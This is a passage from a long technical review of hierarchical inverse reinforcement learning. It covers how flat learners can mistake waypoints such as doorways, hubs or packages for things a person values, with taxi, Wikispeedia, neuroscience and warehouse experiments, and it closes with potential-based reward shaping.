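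However, the learner can compute the sum without listing the sequences, because in this model the choice of an option depends only on the current state. In the example, it can work backwards from B₁. From the last cell before B₁, the probability of finishing the observed path is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. One cell earlier it is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, and at the start it is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.628, the same total as before. Computed this way, the running time grows roughly with the square of the path's length rather than exponentially. For a known set of options, the exponential running time comes from how the published algorithm, Procedure 1, organises the calculation.

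The number of reward functions also adds computation, so Cundy and Filan use Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of scoring every one. This method moves among the possibilities and spends more time on the more probable ones. Their version, based on Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a similar one. For each proposal, it recomputes the driver's values and the probability of the observed trips. If the proposal is more probable than the current reward function, the algorithm moves to it. If the proposal is, say, a quarter as probable, the algorithm moves to it a quarter of the time. The share of time spent at a reward function estimates its posterior probability.

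Recomputing the values for every proposal is slow even in flat Bayesian IRL, where it may have to happen thousands of times, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They instead sample the action values and derive the reward from them, which takes much less computation. This also makes gradients easy to compute, so they can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a faster sampling method that follows gradients. Cundy and Filan had suggested Hamiltonian methods for scaling up BIHRL. But a set of options, like a set of free cells, is discrete and has no gradient, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would not apply directly to the search for options.

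### More trips, more confidence in the wrong reward

In the first test, the hierarchical learner was given the driver's options. Cundy and Filan generated five trips by a hierarchical driver with a fixed true reward. As the learners received more trips, the hierarchical learner continued to assign the true reward a high probability, while the flat learner assigned it a lower and lower one. They plot these probabilities in a bar chart but don't give the numbers in the text.

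More data may not help a flat learner, because it only compares explanations in which the driver has no subgoals. If a wrong reward makes each trip more probable than the true reward does, every trip multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong reward.

For example, suppose that every cell carries a penalty and that the driver's usual way to B₁ passes through B. The taxi reaches B with a passenger who wants to get out there, but it drives on to B₁ and returns to B before dropping the passenger off. Without discounting, driving on is worth 2 less than stopping. A flat model with β = 0.8 that compares only these two actions gives driving on a probability of 17%. It gives driving on at the first visit and stopping at the second a probability of 0.17 × 0.83, or 14%.

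If B and B₁ carried no penalty, neither would the extra loop, so the model would give each action a probability of ½ and the sequence a probability of ¼. Each trip like this therefore raises the odds of the wrong reward against the true one by a factor of about 1.8. The prior favours the true reward by 300 to 1, but after ten trips the data favour the wrong one by about 335 to 1. Further trips make the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

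We don't know whether Cundy and Filan's flat learner made this particular mistake, because they report the probability it assigned to the true reward but not which cells it inferred to be free instead. The test shows that ignoring options led the learner to the wrong reward, but not that it mistook the ends of the options for places the driver liked. The learner also could not have inferred a doorway bonus large enough to keep the taxi there, because it could make cells free but not give them positive rewards.

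There is also little evidence. The error bars in the chart show only how much the result varies between runs of the sampling algorithm with different random seeds, not how much it would vary with other drivers, trips or sets of free cells.

### When the learner does not know the options

An observer rarely knows which routines a person has. In principle, the learner can treat the driver's options as a second unknown and average over every possible set of them, but there are too many sets to do this in practice. A fixed routine for moving around the grid assigns one of four directions to each of the 25 cells, so there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, possible routines, and any collection of them could be the driver's set of options. (Cundy and Filan's general formula swaps the base and the exponent, so it gives far fewer routines.)

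Cundy and Filan made the problem manageable with a restrictive prior, under which the driver has at most three options, each following a shortest path to one of 16 cells close to the landmarks. They excluded the nine cells in the middle of the grid because a taxi driver would have little reason to practise driving to them. This leaves 697 possible sets of options, including the empty set. With the 68,406 reward functions, that makes about 48 million combinations. The sampling algorithm now changes the reward function and the set of options together, and counts how often it visits each reward function regardless of the options.

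After five trips by a driver with β = 0.8, the hierarchical learner gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, and the flat learner gave it less than 0.03.

The difference between the learners is more informative than the flat learner's low probability alone. From the same five trips, the hierarchical learner put more than half of its probability on the true reward, even though it also had to infer the options. The flat learner put just under 0.03 on it. Taken alone, that figure might be low only because five trips are too few to identify one reward among tens of thousands. It would still be an increase if the true reward had even one free cell, because the prior then gave that reward at most 1 chance in 150.

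The hierarchical learner had a large advantage because Cundy and Filan simulated the driver with the same model that the learner assumes, in which the driver chooses options with Boltzmann probabilities and follows each one to its end. The quoted probabilities are also for learners that use the driver's actual β, which an observer of a real person would have to estimate. A real driver might reconsider halfway, or have a favourite route through the middle of the grid, and then the hierarchical learner's model would be wrong too. The experiment shows that a learner with the right model of planning can recover a reward that a flat learner misses. Whether people plan this way is a separate question, so Cundy and Filan's test on human players of a Wikipedia game matters.

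The restrictive prior also limits the method. Cundy and Filan say their sampling algorithm would not scale to the roughly 150 options that best fitted the Wikipedia players. They suggest that good models of human behaviour could help identify likely options before the learner has any trip data.

### Later work on hidden plans

The taxi experiment appears to have no replication from 2025 or 2026, and no direct successor that repeats its comparison. Several related papers avoid the problem of hidden options by giving the learner more information.

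*Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Hsu and Lee, 2022) used the same taxi world but labelled every step of the demonstrations with its subtask, such as getting the passenger or driving to a landmark. The learner has a separate reward function for each subtask, and the functions share parts of a neural network. It can also ignore irrelevant details, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is on its way to the pickup, which reduces the 500 states to 125 for that subtask. Its rewards led to better driving than those learned by standard maximum-entropy IRL and by a version with a single neural network, although both also received the labels. This shows that knowing the subtasks helps, but it doesn't show what a learner infers when it doesn't know them. The routines in this version lead exactly to the landmarks, so they don't produce the detours that make Cundy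 and Filan's driver hard to interpret.

*SPLASH!* (2025), a method for long adversarial tasks, likewise records which option the demonstrator chooses instead of only the low-level actions. Other methods learn options or subgoals together with rewards, and *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) briefly reviews them.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), the most closely related recent work, treats the plans as hidden. It teaches a robot arm new tasks from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, proposes short programs that might describe the demonstrator's intent, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner then estimates how likely the demonstration would be under each program.

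As in BIHRL, this probability is a sum over plans that the observer can't see, with one β for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out. There are typically infinitely many plans, so the method uses a finite sample of plans that fit the demonstration and alternatives that would have achieved the same goal. If someone puts a mug straight onto a coaster, the sample might also include a plan to pull the coaster closer first. A plan counts as better if there are many low-effort ways to carry it out. Under the model, people therefore tend to prefer plans that are hard to get wrong, much as the taxi driver prefers a reliable routine.

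The method raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 points with three, compared with systems in which a vision-language model plans without this scoring. Those systems do not use flat IRL, so the improvement does not measure how much a flat model of planning would have lowered the success rate.

BIHRL treats a subgoal as part of how the driver plans and leaves it out of the reward, whereas the program inferred in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* can include subgoals as part of what the demonstrator intended. Zandonati and colleagues reason that a detour is evidence for an intended subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. The taxi driver's trip through B₁ meets this condition, since the direct trip is two moves shorter. A robot that learned from this driver could therefore conclude that every delivery to B must go through B₁.

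## Wikipedia players who navigate through well-known pages

To test their model on people, Cundy and Filan used records of Wikispeedia, an online game in which a player gets two random articles from a small version of Wikipedia and tries to get from the first to the second in as few clicks as possible. The player sees only the links on the current page.

Players often begin by going to a hub, an article with links to many different subjects. West and Leskovec (2012) analysed more than 30,000 games in *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks*. In games that could be won in three clicks, the starting article had about 30 outgoing links on average, and the player's first click led to an article with 80 to 100. After that, players relied more on how closely a link's subject was related to the target. One player got from "Dik-dik", a small antelope, to "Albert Einstein" by going through the hub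 "Water", then "Electron" and "Quantum mechanics". Countries are also convenient hubs. *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network* (Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson, 2026) reports that 1,551 of the game's 4,592 articles link to "United States".

### How a click on a hub becomes evidence about the target

Cundy and Filan model a player who loses 1 for each click and gains 20 on reaching the target, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The learner is given these values and has to infer only which page is the target. It can't add a reward for passing through a hub, but it may infer the wrong target, one that makes the hub look like a better choice than it was.

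Suppose a player on a page with 20 links clicks "United States", and the true target and a false one are both two clicks from there. If the player wanted the false target, this was the best link, because the other 19 lead to pages three clicks from it. If the player wanted the true target, they overlooked a better link, which leads to a page one click from it. The remaining 18 links lead to pages three clicks from the true target.

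With these rewards, a link to a page one, two or three clicks from the target has a value of 17.00, 14.30 or 11.87, respectively. A flat model with β = 1 therefore gives the click on "United States" a probability of 37% if the player wants the false target and 6% if the player wants the true one. This single click multiplies the odds of the false target by about 6.5.

Suppose the player starts the routine "go to United States" 30% of the time, whatever the target, and otherwise chooses as before. The probabilities become 56% and 34%, so the click is only 1.7 times as likely under the wrong target. (In Cundy and Filan's model, the chance of starting a routine also depends on the target.) A learner whose model includes the routine gives the click less weight, so later clicks can more easily correct the mistake.

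West and Leskovec included in their prediction method a count of how often the player had passed up a direct link to a candidate target. They expected a high count to be strong evidence against the candidate, but training gave the count almost no weight. They concluded that players often miss the best links because they don't expect them and the articles are long.

### The test and its results

Cundy and Filan modeled a player with options for reaching the m pages that appeared most often in the games used for fitting. The top five were "United States", "Europe", "United Kingdom", "England" and "Earth".

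Cundy and Filan left out games in which the player used the browser's back button, because the available actions would then depend on the previous page as well as the current one. This probably removed many games, since West and Leskovec found that players click back about once every two games on average. It also removed games in which players visibly changed their minds, which would have been useful for testing whether people commit to routines. They also dropped paths of more than 20 steps, which made up less than 0.3% of the data, and ignored pages without links. They used half of the remaining paths to fit the model and half to test it.

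The test comes from West and Leskovec. The learner sees the first few pages of a game and has to pick the target from two candidates. One is the true target, and the other is a random page equally far from the player's current page, so the learner can't succeed just by picking the nearer one. The learner picks the candidate that makes the observed clicks more probable, and guessing would be right half the time. The player's current page is never a candidate, so the test doesn't show whether a learner would mistake a hub for the target when the player arrives there.

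On average, the flat model picked the true target 62% of the time, and the model with options 66%. The best fit had about 150 options and β = 0.4 for choosing among links and options. Cundy and Filan fixed the β inside options at 3.0 in advance, because its exact value mattered little in early trials as long as it was much larger than the other β. They find 150 options plausible, since a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

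Options also halved the negative log marginal likelihood, which measures how improbable the players' clicks are under the model, given the true targets. Halving it is equivalent, on average, to taking the square root of each click's probability. If the flat model gave a typical click a probability of 4%, the same as a random choice among 25 links, the model with options would give it 20%. Cundy and Filan report this improvement only for the half of the data they used for fitting. Changing β made almost no difference to the flat model's fit, which suggests that distance to the target alone explains few of the clicks.

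West and Leskovec's best method did considerably better at picking the target. After three clicks it was right about 80% of the time, whether the game took four, five or six clicks. It used features they designed by hand after studying how people play, such as the number of links on the next page and the similarity between its text and the target's. It also learned separate weights for each click, so that hubs could matter more at the start. Cundy and Filan's model used no text and was about as accurate as West and Leskovec's simple baseline, which picks the candidate whose text most resembles the current page. The comparison is approximate, because West and Leskovec drew false targets only from pages that had been targets in some game.

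### What a gain of four points means

The flat model picks the wrong target in 38% of games and the model with options in 34%, so options remove about a tenth of the errors. Cundy and Filan don't report error bars or the number of test games. If there were 5,000 predictions, the standard error of the difference would be about one percentage point, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a four-point gain.

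The large improvement in likelihood is compatible with the small one in accuracy because accuracy depends only on which of two targets makes the clicks more probable. Anything that makes the clicks more probable under both targets may leave accuracy unchanged. In the example above, the routine raises the probability of the hub click from 6% to 34% under the true target, but the learner still picks the false one. Much of the better fit may come from capturing players' tendency to click on "United States" and "Europe", which is little help in identifying their target.

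This also makes it harder to credit the gain to hierarchical planning. Cundy and Filan chose the options by counting how often players visited each page, and the flat model didn't have this information. A flat model that made clicks on popular pages more likely might also have improved, but they don't report this comparison. They also didn't try a flat learner that could place rewards on hubs, which would have tested directly for a doorway bonus.

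Bertics and colleagues later built a model based only on click popularity, using a larger set of 70,770 games. From each page, the model follows each link about as often as people did, with no target and no memory of earlier pages. They compared how quickly groups of human and simulated players who leave the same article diverge. The popularity model reproduced part of the human pattern, but a significant part extended over several clicks. Options would produce a pattern like this, but so would flat planning towards a target, because a player's target stays the same from one click to the next.

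Players might also choose hubs because they don't know the network. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025) describes going to a hub as a way to manage uncertainty, since a page with many links is more likely to offer a route to the target's subject. A player who weighs every click could therefore prefer hubs too. Cundy and Filan's flat model can't represent this, because it calculates values as if the player knew every link. The model with options may do better partly because it makes up for this false assumption.

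The experiment shows that options help predict what people want in a real task, even with a crude list of routines. It offers weaker evidence that people commit to those routines, and it doesn't measure how often flat IRL would mistake a hub for something a player values.

### Ninety-nine boring days

Wikispeedia is unusual because the game records what each player was trying to reach. Usually researchers can check a learner's predictions of a person's actions, but not the values it infers. In a post on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans argue that good predictions can therefore be misleading. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if it got two wrong, it would score lower than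 the false model.

Counting correct days ignores how confident each prediction was. The log-score includes confidence by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened. If the false model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, its log-score over 100 days is 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −5.6. The model with the correct goal scores higher if it gives the right action a probability above 94.6% every day. If the goal comes on day 1,000 and the false model's confidence rises to 99.9%, the correct model needs more than 99.2%. As plans get longer, smaller errors in the correct model are enough to give the false model the higher score.

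Steinhardt and Evans also tested a smaller example, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and waits until the last one. After six days, a learner that assumes she plans rationally, apart from noise, assigns a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing isn't worth the effort to her. That hypothesis fits her behavior on all eight days she waits. When she finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner, which allows for people giving too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to the hypothesis that she doesn't care.

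Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more detail than these examples. The way a student studies, for instance, might show that the work is preparation for an exam, and a model that captured this would predict the details better. They call the objection reasonable but answer it with an example from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet models built on such trees predicted the next word less well than n-gram models, which use only the last few words. The tree structure seems to matter mainly in uncommon sentences, so modelling it correctly barely improves the average score.

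That answer is only partly convincing today. Large neural language models predict text far better than n-gram models, partly because they use connections between distant words. This strengthens the objection, since it shows that long-range structure can greatly improve prediction given enough data and a flexible enough model. But these models learned from text without linguists building parse trees into them. The best predictor still need not be the one that states the correct theory explicitly, and IRL needs an explicit reward function. Both points apply to Wikispeedia, where adding options to a model of planning improved its predictions, but West and Leskovec's features predicted targets better still without any account of how players plan.

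### From small prediction errors to large reward errors

Mathematical results show that the problem isn't limited to invented examples. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove something similar for problems with continuous actions, but their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observes. They consider this unlikely in practice and also prove a more hopeful result:

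expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the real and assumed behaviour

The difference on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action changes as the reward parameters change. The bound requires c to be positive, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

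The bound gives little protection in the case of the 99 days. Enjoying the task and wanting the goal lead to the same actions almost every day, so c is tiny or zero. A small difference in behaviour therefore allows a large error in the reward. When rewards affect behaviour more clearly, better models can help. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten people playing a lunar-landing game, then inferred the position of the landing pad from the program's play. The closer the learner's model came to this human-like play, the smaller the error. They did not test people or agents that plan with options.

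Observing a person in new situations can separate some of the explanations. If a shortcut to the goal appears, someone who enjoys the boring tasks will carry on with them, while someone who only wants the goal will take the shortcut. But Steinhardt and Evans don't think predicting behaviour in every situation would be enough to identify a person's values. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his actions in a wide range of situations but may be false. In their view, standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

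## Whether people value the waypoints they plan through

Assigning reward to a doorway is a mistake only if the person doesn't value the doorway for its own sake. The gridworld and the taxi task were built so that waypoints had no value of their own. Real people might value some of the places and steps they plan through, and a flat learner that assigns reward to those would then be right, even if only by luck.

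*A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) studied this question with a delivery game based on Dietterich's taxi problem. Players used a joystick to steer a truck to a package and then to a house. The truck turned to a random angle after every move, so each move took some thought. Reaching the package is an obvious subgoal, but a flat planner, which doesn't group moves into routines, would also drive there first because every delivery requires it. The route therefore can't show whether players plan in routines, so the experimenters looked for evidence in the brain.

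### A package that jumps

On two-thirds of the deliveries, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. The experimenters chose places that kept the total distance from the truck to the package and then to the house the same. These places form an ellipse around the truck and the house, so a jump can change the distance to the subgoal (the package) without changing the total distance to the goal (the house).

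In reinforcement learning, a prediction error is the difference between how well things turn out and how well the agent expected them to. In the experimenters' model, a delivery is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, so a truck n steps from the house is in a state worth 0.9ⁿ. The option "get the package" has its own values, which depend in the same way on the distance to the package and a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching it. Before the truck arrives, the error at either level is

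error = 0.9^(1 + steps left after the move) − 0.9^(steps left before the move)

An ordinary move reduces the number of steps by one, so the error is zero. Suppose the truck is 4 steps from the package and 8 from the house, and the package jumps as the truck makes its next move.

| Where the package lands | Steps to package | Steps to house | Error for the delivery | Error for the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
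| Nearer the truck, same total | 2 | 7 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Farther from the truck, same total | 5 | 7 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Elsewhere, both distances as expected | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| On a shorter route | 3 | 6 | +0.05 | 0 |

A flat agent that values only deliveries has no errors in the last column. If a player's brain responds more to the first two kinds of jump than to the third, that would therefore suggest the player is tracking the subgoal separately.

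Nine people played while the experimenters recorded their brain activity with EEG. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the package jumped, the voltage at the top of the head was lower when the jump had moved the package farther away than when it had left the distance unchanged (p < 0.01). Bad news about rewards produces a similar dip, although usually somewhat earlier.

Thirty other people played in an MRI scanner. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the front of the brain, and in the anterior insula on both sides increased with the added distance to the package. These effects remained when the analysis accounted for how far the package had moved across the screen, which makes it less likely that they came only from players shifting their gaze. A smaller scanning study of 14 people tested jumps towards the truck and found more activity in the right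 nucleus accumbens (p < 0.05), an area that often responds to unexpected rewards, but not in the left.

### What players would trade for a package

These signals could arise because players use a pseudo-reward to steer towards the package, or because they find picking it up rewarding in the ordinary sense. In the second case, even a flat planner would have a prediction error when the package jumped, so brain activity at the moment of a jump can't distinguish the two explanations.

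The models make different predictions about whether a player would accept a longer delivery to reach a package sooner. An agent that uses pseudo-reward only while carrying out an option chooses among options by the true reward it expects from them, so it should not accept the delay, but an agent that values the package itself should sometimes accept it.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested this with 22 more people, who chose between two packages at the start of each trial. Each player made 100 choices in the main phase and carried out the delivery after about a third of them. Their choices depended strongly on the total distance (average regression coefficient −7.6, p < 0.001) and hardly at all on the distance to the package (−0.16, p = 0.43). Even when the two total distances were similar, players did not noticeably prefer the nearer package.

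The experimenters also fitted two models to each player's choices, one with a reward only for the delivery and one with an additional reward for the package. The average Bayes factor, which compares how well two models account for the data, was 4.31 in favour of the delivery-only model, which is moderate evidence. The model with both rewards can always fit at least as well, because its package reward can be set to zero, but the extra reward improved the fit too little to justify adding it.

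This test works for the brain data. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a package is worth half as much as a delivery. Two deliveries each take 12 steps, with the package 3 steps away in one and 9 in the other. The player should prefer the nearer package, and keep preferring it until its delivery takes more than 20 steps, so a package reward of this size would have been hard to miss.

The test provides less evidence about whether people enjoy picking up packages, because both choices include a pickup and any reward for it cancels out unless the player discounts later rewards. Players may have preferred short deliveries only because each move took effort. Without discounting, even someone who loved picking up packages would have had no preference between a near package and a far one at the same total distance.

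A doorway bonus, by contrast, is the number of extra steps a person would take to visit a place they could have skipped. Measuring it would require a choice between two equally paid deliveries, a longer one with a package and a shorter one without. The experiment did not offer this choice.

### Later scans complicate the brain signal

Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues ran two more experiments with the game in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*. In the first, 30 people saw packages jump towards the truck, and activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate. The earlier scan had also found a rise there when packages jumped away, so the region seems to respond to surprises about the subgoal whether they are good or bad.

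This weakens the link with pseudo-reward, because a signal that trains an option has to distinguish better from worse. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the response may instead mark events worth learning from. They also suggest that the region may be tracking the second leg of the trip, since a package nearer to the truck is farther from the house when the total distance is fixed.

The new experiment found no effect in the nucleus accumbens (p = 0.94). The paper presents this as agreeing with the 2011 study, although that study reported an effect on the right side. The two studies may also share some data. The participants in the new experiment have the same age range, average age and number of men as those recruited for the 14-person scan, and the average length of a scanning run is identical, even though the sample sizes differ.

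In the second experiment, with 40 people, each jump changed both the distance to the package and the total distance. The medial prefrontal cortex responded to changes in the total distance but not in the distance to the package, even under a lenient statistical threshold. The two changes were moderately correlated (0.31), which makes a separate effect of the distance to the package harder to detect. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues think it more likely that players attended to the goal once the total distance was changing too. If so, the subgoal signal depends on the situation, which would be unexpected if people steadily valued the subgoal.

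Players in this experiment also received a random tip or penalty of 25 points, convertible to money, after each delivery. Tips raised activity in the putamen, near the accumbens, while changes in the distance to the package had no effect in the accumbens. Changes in the total distance had no effect there either, even though players earned points for short deliveries, so the lack of a response in the accumbens doesn't show that people value money but not packages.

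A gambling task produced a clearer signal for an intermediate result. In *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013), 28 people chose one of two casinos and then played two of its four slot machines. They won 10 cents if their points reached a target and lost 10 cents otherwise. The second machine's points and the casino's result appeared at the same moment, and a player could get fewer points than expected and still win. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, tracked both the surprise about the machine's points and the surprise about the casino's result.

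The points counted only toward a win, so this looks like a reward signal for a mere means, but the brain could also have been tracking the points to learn which machine to choose next. The machines' average payouts drifted over time, so an unexpected number of points was informative whether or not the player enjoyed getting them.

### When a means becomes an end

People sometimes come to want for its own sake what they first wanted only as a means. John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* was money, which is worth only what it can buy, though many people come to desire it for itself. A commuter who first walked through a park to save time may also grow fond of the park. A flat learner that assigns reward to the park would then describe the commuter correctly, while a learner that attributes every visit to a routine would leave out something the commuter cares about.

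An experiment by Rosenbaum, Gong and Potts, published in 2014 as *Pre-Crastination*, is harder to reconcile with the delivery result. They asked students to walk down an alley, pick up one of two buckets on the way and carry it to the end, choosing whichever seemed easier. The walk was equally long either way, but most students picked up the bucket nearer the start and so carried it farther. The students accepted extra effort to complete a subgoal early, which the delivery players showed no sign of doing.

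A flat learner could explain this with a reward for having a bucket in hand, discounted over time. Rosenbaum and colleagues proposed that people pick up a bucket early so they no longer have to remember to do it. If so, the students valued having one less thing to remember, and would have had no interest in a bucket that wasn't part of the task. In the delivery game, the package stayed visible on the screen, and the player had nothing else to remember after choosing it. This may explain why the two experiments had different results, though no one appears to have tested it.

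Choices between equally long routes are also ambiguous. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (Botvinick and Weinstein, 2014) reviews an experiment by Wiener and Mallot in which people navigated a virtual environment divided into regions. Two routes to the goal were equally long, but one crossed two region boundaries and the other crossed only one. People tended to choose the route with one crossing. A flat learner would have to infer that they disliked boundaries or liked something along the route they chose. Wiener and Mallot concluded that people first plan from region to region and fill in the details later, so a route with fewer crossings is simpler to plan.

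People may even choose a waypoint without valuing it for itself. In another experiment described by Diuk and colleagues, 40 people learned which places in a small town were next to each other, without travelling through the town. Before learning which delivery they would have to make, they chose where to put a bus stop that they could reach in one step from anywhere. Of the 23 who could draw an accurate map afterwards, 18 put the stop at a bottleneck, compared with about one in five expected by chance. They wanted the stop there because it would probably shorten the delivery.

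The most direct way to tell a means from an end is to make the end worthless and see whether the agent still pursues the means. Botvinick and Weinstein describe a study that did this with rats that had learned action sequences to earn food. Once the rats had eaten their fill of that food, they immediately performed the sequences less. If they had come to enjoy the actions themselves, being full should have mattered less. A similar test could remove the walker's reason for reaching the goal and check whether the walker still goes to the familiar doorway.

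### How people interpret someone else's detour

Human observers face the same problem as an IRL algorithm when they watch someone take a detour. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) studied how people solve it. The study used diagrams of a warehouse with nine items in three rows and three delivery points. A worker had to collect one, two or three items from a list and take them to a delivery point. Workers could also pick up unlisted items if this added no steps, so the path didn't directly reveal which items they needed.

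Twenty-nine people judged 22 jobs. For each job, they saw eight paths and had to say how many different lists the workers were using and which items were on each. Some paths detoured to an item, which is strong evidence that the item was on the list. Others were shortest paths that passed every listed item, so people had to judge whether the worker had passed the items by coincidence.

Nakahashi and colleagues modelled these judgements with Bayesian inference. The simulated worker pays 2 for each move and receives 100 at the delivery point, but only after collecting every item on the list in order. The model divides the path at the items. Within each stretch, it treats the worker as Boltzmann-rational (β = 6) and heading for the next item:

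P(path | list) = Π_m Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, g_m)

Here g_m is the current target, either an item or the delivery point, and t indexes the steps the worker takes while heading for it. A path that misses a listed item has probability zero.

The model must also infer how many lists there are. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of lists but favours reusing existing ones. With the setting in the experiment, the eighth path has only about a 0.2% prior chance of needing a new list. If half of the shortest paths to a delivery point pass item 1, one path that passes it is weak evidence that the item is on a list. All eight paths would pass it by chance only 1 time in 256, so if they all do, the model will probably put the item on a list.

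Nakahashi and colleagues compared the share of people who selected each possible list with the probability the model gave it, and found a correlation of 0.973. A version of the model that treated each path separately reached 0.644, and one that assumed the worker needed every item on the path reached 0.495. A third alternative, which counted how often each possible list was compatible with the paths, reached 0.267. In one job, every path included item 5 along with various other items. For both people and the full model, the most likely list was item 5 alone, while the alternatives inferred extra lists.

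The correlation is impressive, but people were nearly unanimous about most lists, which makes a very high correlation easier to reach. It shows that the model separates the obvious cases correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the model captures degrees of doubt.

In this model, an item on the list is required for the final reward but earns no reward of its own. If fetching item 5 adds two moves, for a penalty of 4, a bonus of 5 on the item would also explain why the worker fetches it. If a shelf later blocks the way and fetching the item adds ten moves, the penalty rises to 20. A worker who wanted only the bonus would now leave the item behind, whereas a worker who needs it for the delivery will still fetch it. The model also doesn't predict the repeated visits that a repeatable bonus would, because the worker has no reason to return to the item after collecting it.

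The experiment doesn't show that people would choose this interpretation unprompted. The instructions explained that workers followed lists, and neither the participants nor any of the four models could conclude that a worker simply liked item 5. In other circumstances, people make something like the flat learner's mistake. Schachner and Carey (2013), cited by Nakahashi and colleagues, found that when people can't explain someone's movements, they take the movements themselves to be the goal.

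An observer who used the warehouse model to interpret the walker at the familiar doorway would make the same mistake as a robot that learned from the taxi driver. The observer would take a habitual waypoint for a required one and expect the walker to go there even when it was very inconvenient.

The difference between these interpretations matters to anyone who wants to help. Nakahashi and colleagues simulated a helper that watched a worker set off, inferred which items were on the worker's list and fetched one of them. After seeing only a few earlier paths, the helper was almost as useful as one that was given the lists from the start. Fetching an item saves the worker steps if the item is only a requirement, but a worker who took the detour for pleasure would rather have made the trip without help.

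## Doorway rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

A learner can infer a reward for reaching a doorway that nobody values. A machine that acts on the inferred reward will still act correctly if the extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Designers of reinforcement learning agents have long wanted extra rewards with this property, because an agent often learns faster when it is rewarded for progress as well as for finishing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged.

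### Potential-based shaping

Their method starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number. Every move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof takes only a few lines. If an agent starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted extra reward over the first T steps is

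[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens along the rest of the sum, so only −Φ(s₀) and γ^T Φ(s_T) remain. If γ is below 1, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and a policy that was best before is still best. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a method for training robot arms, uses the same argument in continuous time, where the extra reward is the rate of change of e^(−λt)Φ and its total is again minus the starting potential.

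The cancellation also works after any particular first action, so the optimal action values become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Because every action in a state loses the same amount, the numerator and every term of the denominator in the Boltzmann formula are multiplied by exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels. A Boltzmann-rational agent behaves identically with and without shaping, including how often it makes each mistake. An observer could not tell which of the two reward functions the agent has from any number of demonstrations.

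On the 3×3 grid, suppose that D has a potential of x and every other cell has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the walker gains x on entering D and loses x on leaving, so the long route still totals −5 and the direct route −3. With γ = 0.9, the walker gains 0.9x on entering D and loses x on leaving. The long route enters D on its second step and leaves on its third, so discounted to the start, the gain is 0.9 × 0.9x = 0.81x and the loss is 0.9² × x = 0.81x, and they cancel. The flat learner in the hand-worked example inferred a reward of 4.20 for entering D but no penalty for leaving. If it had also inferred the corresponding penalty, its error would have been harmless.

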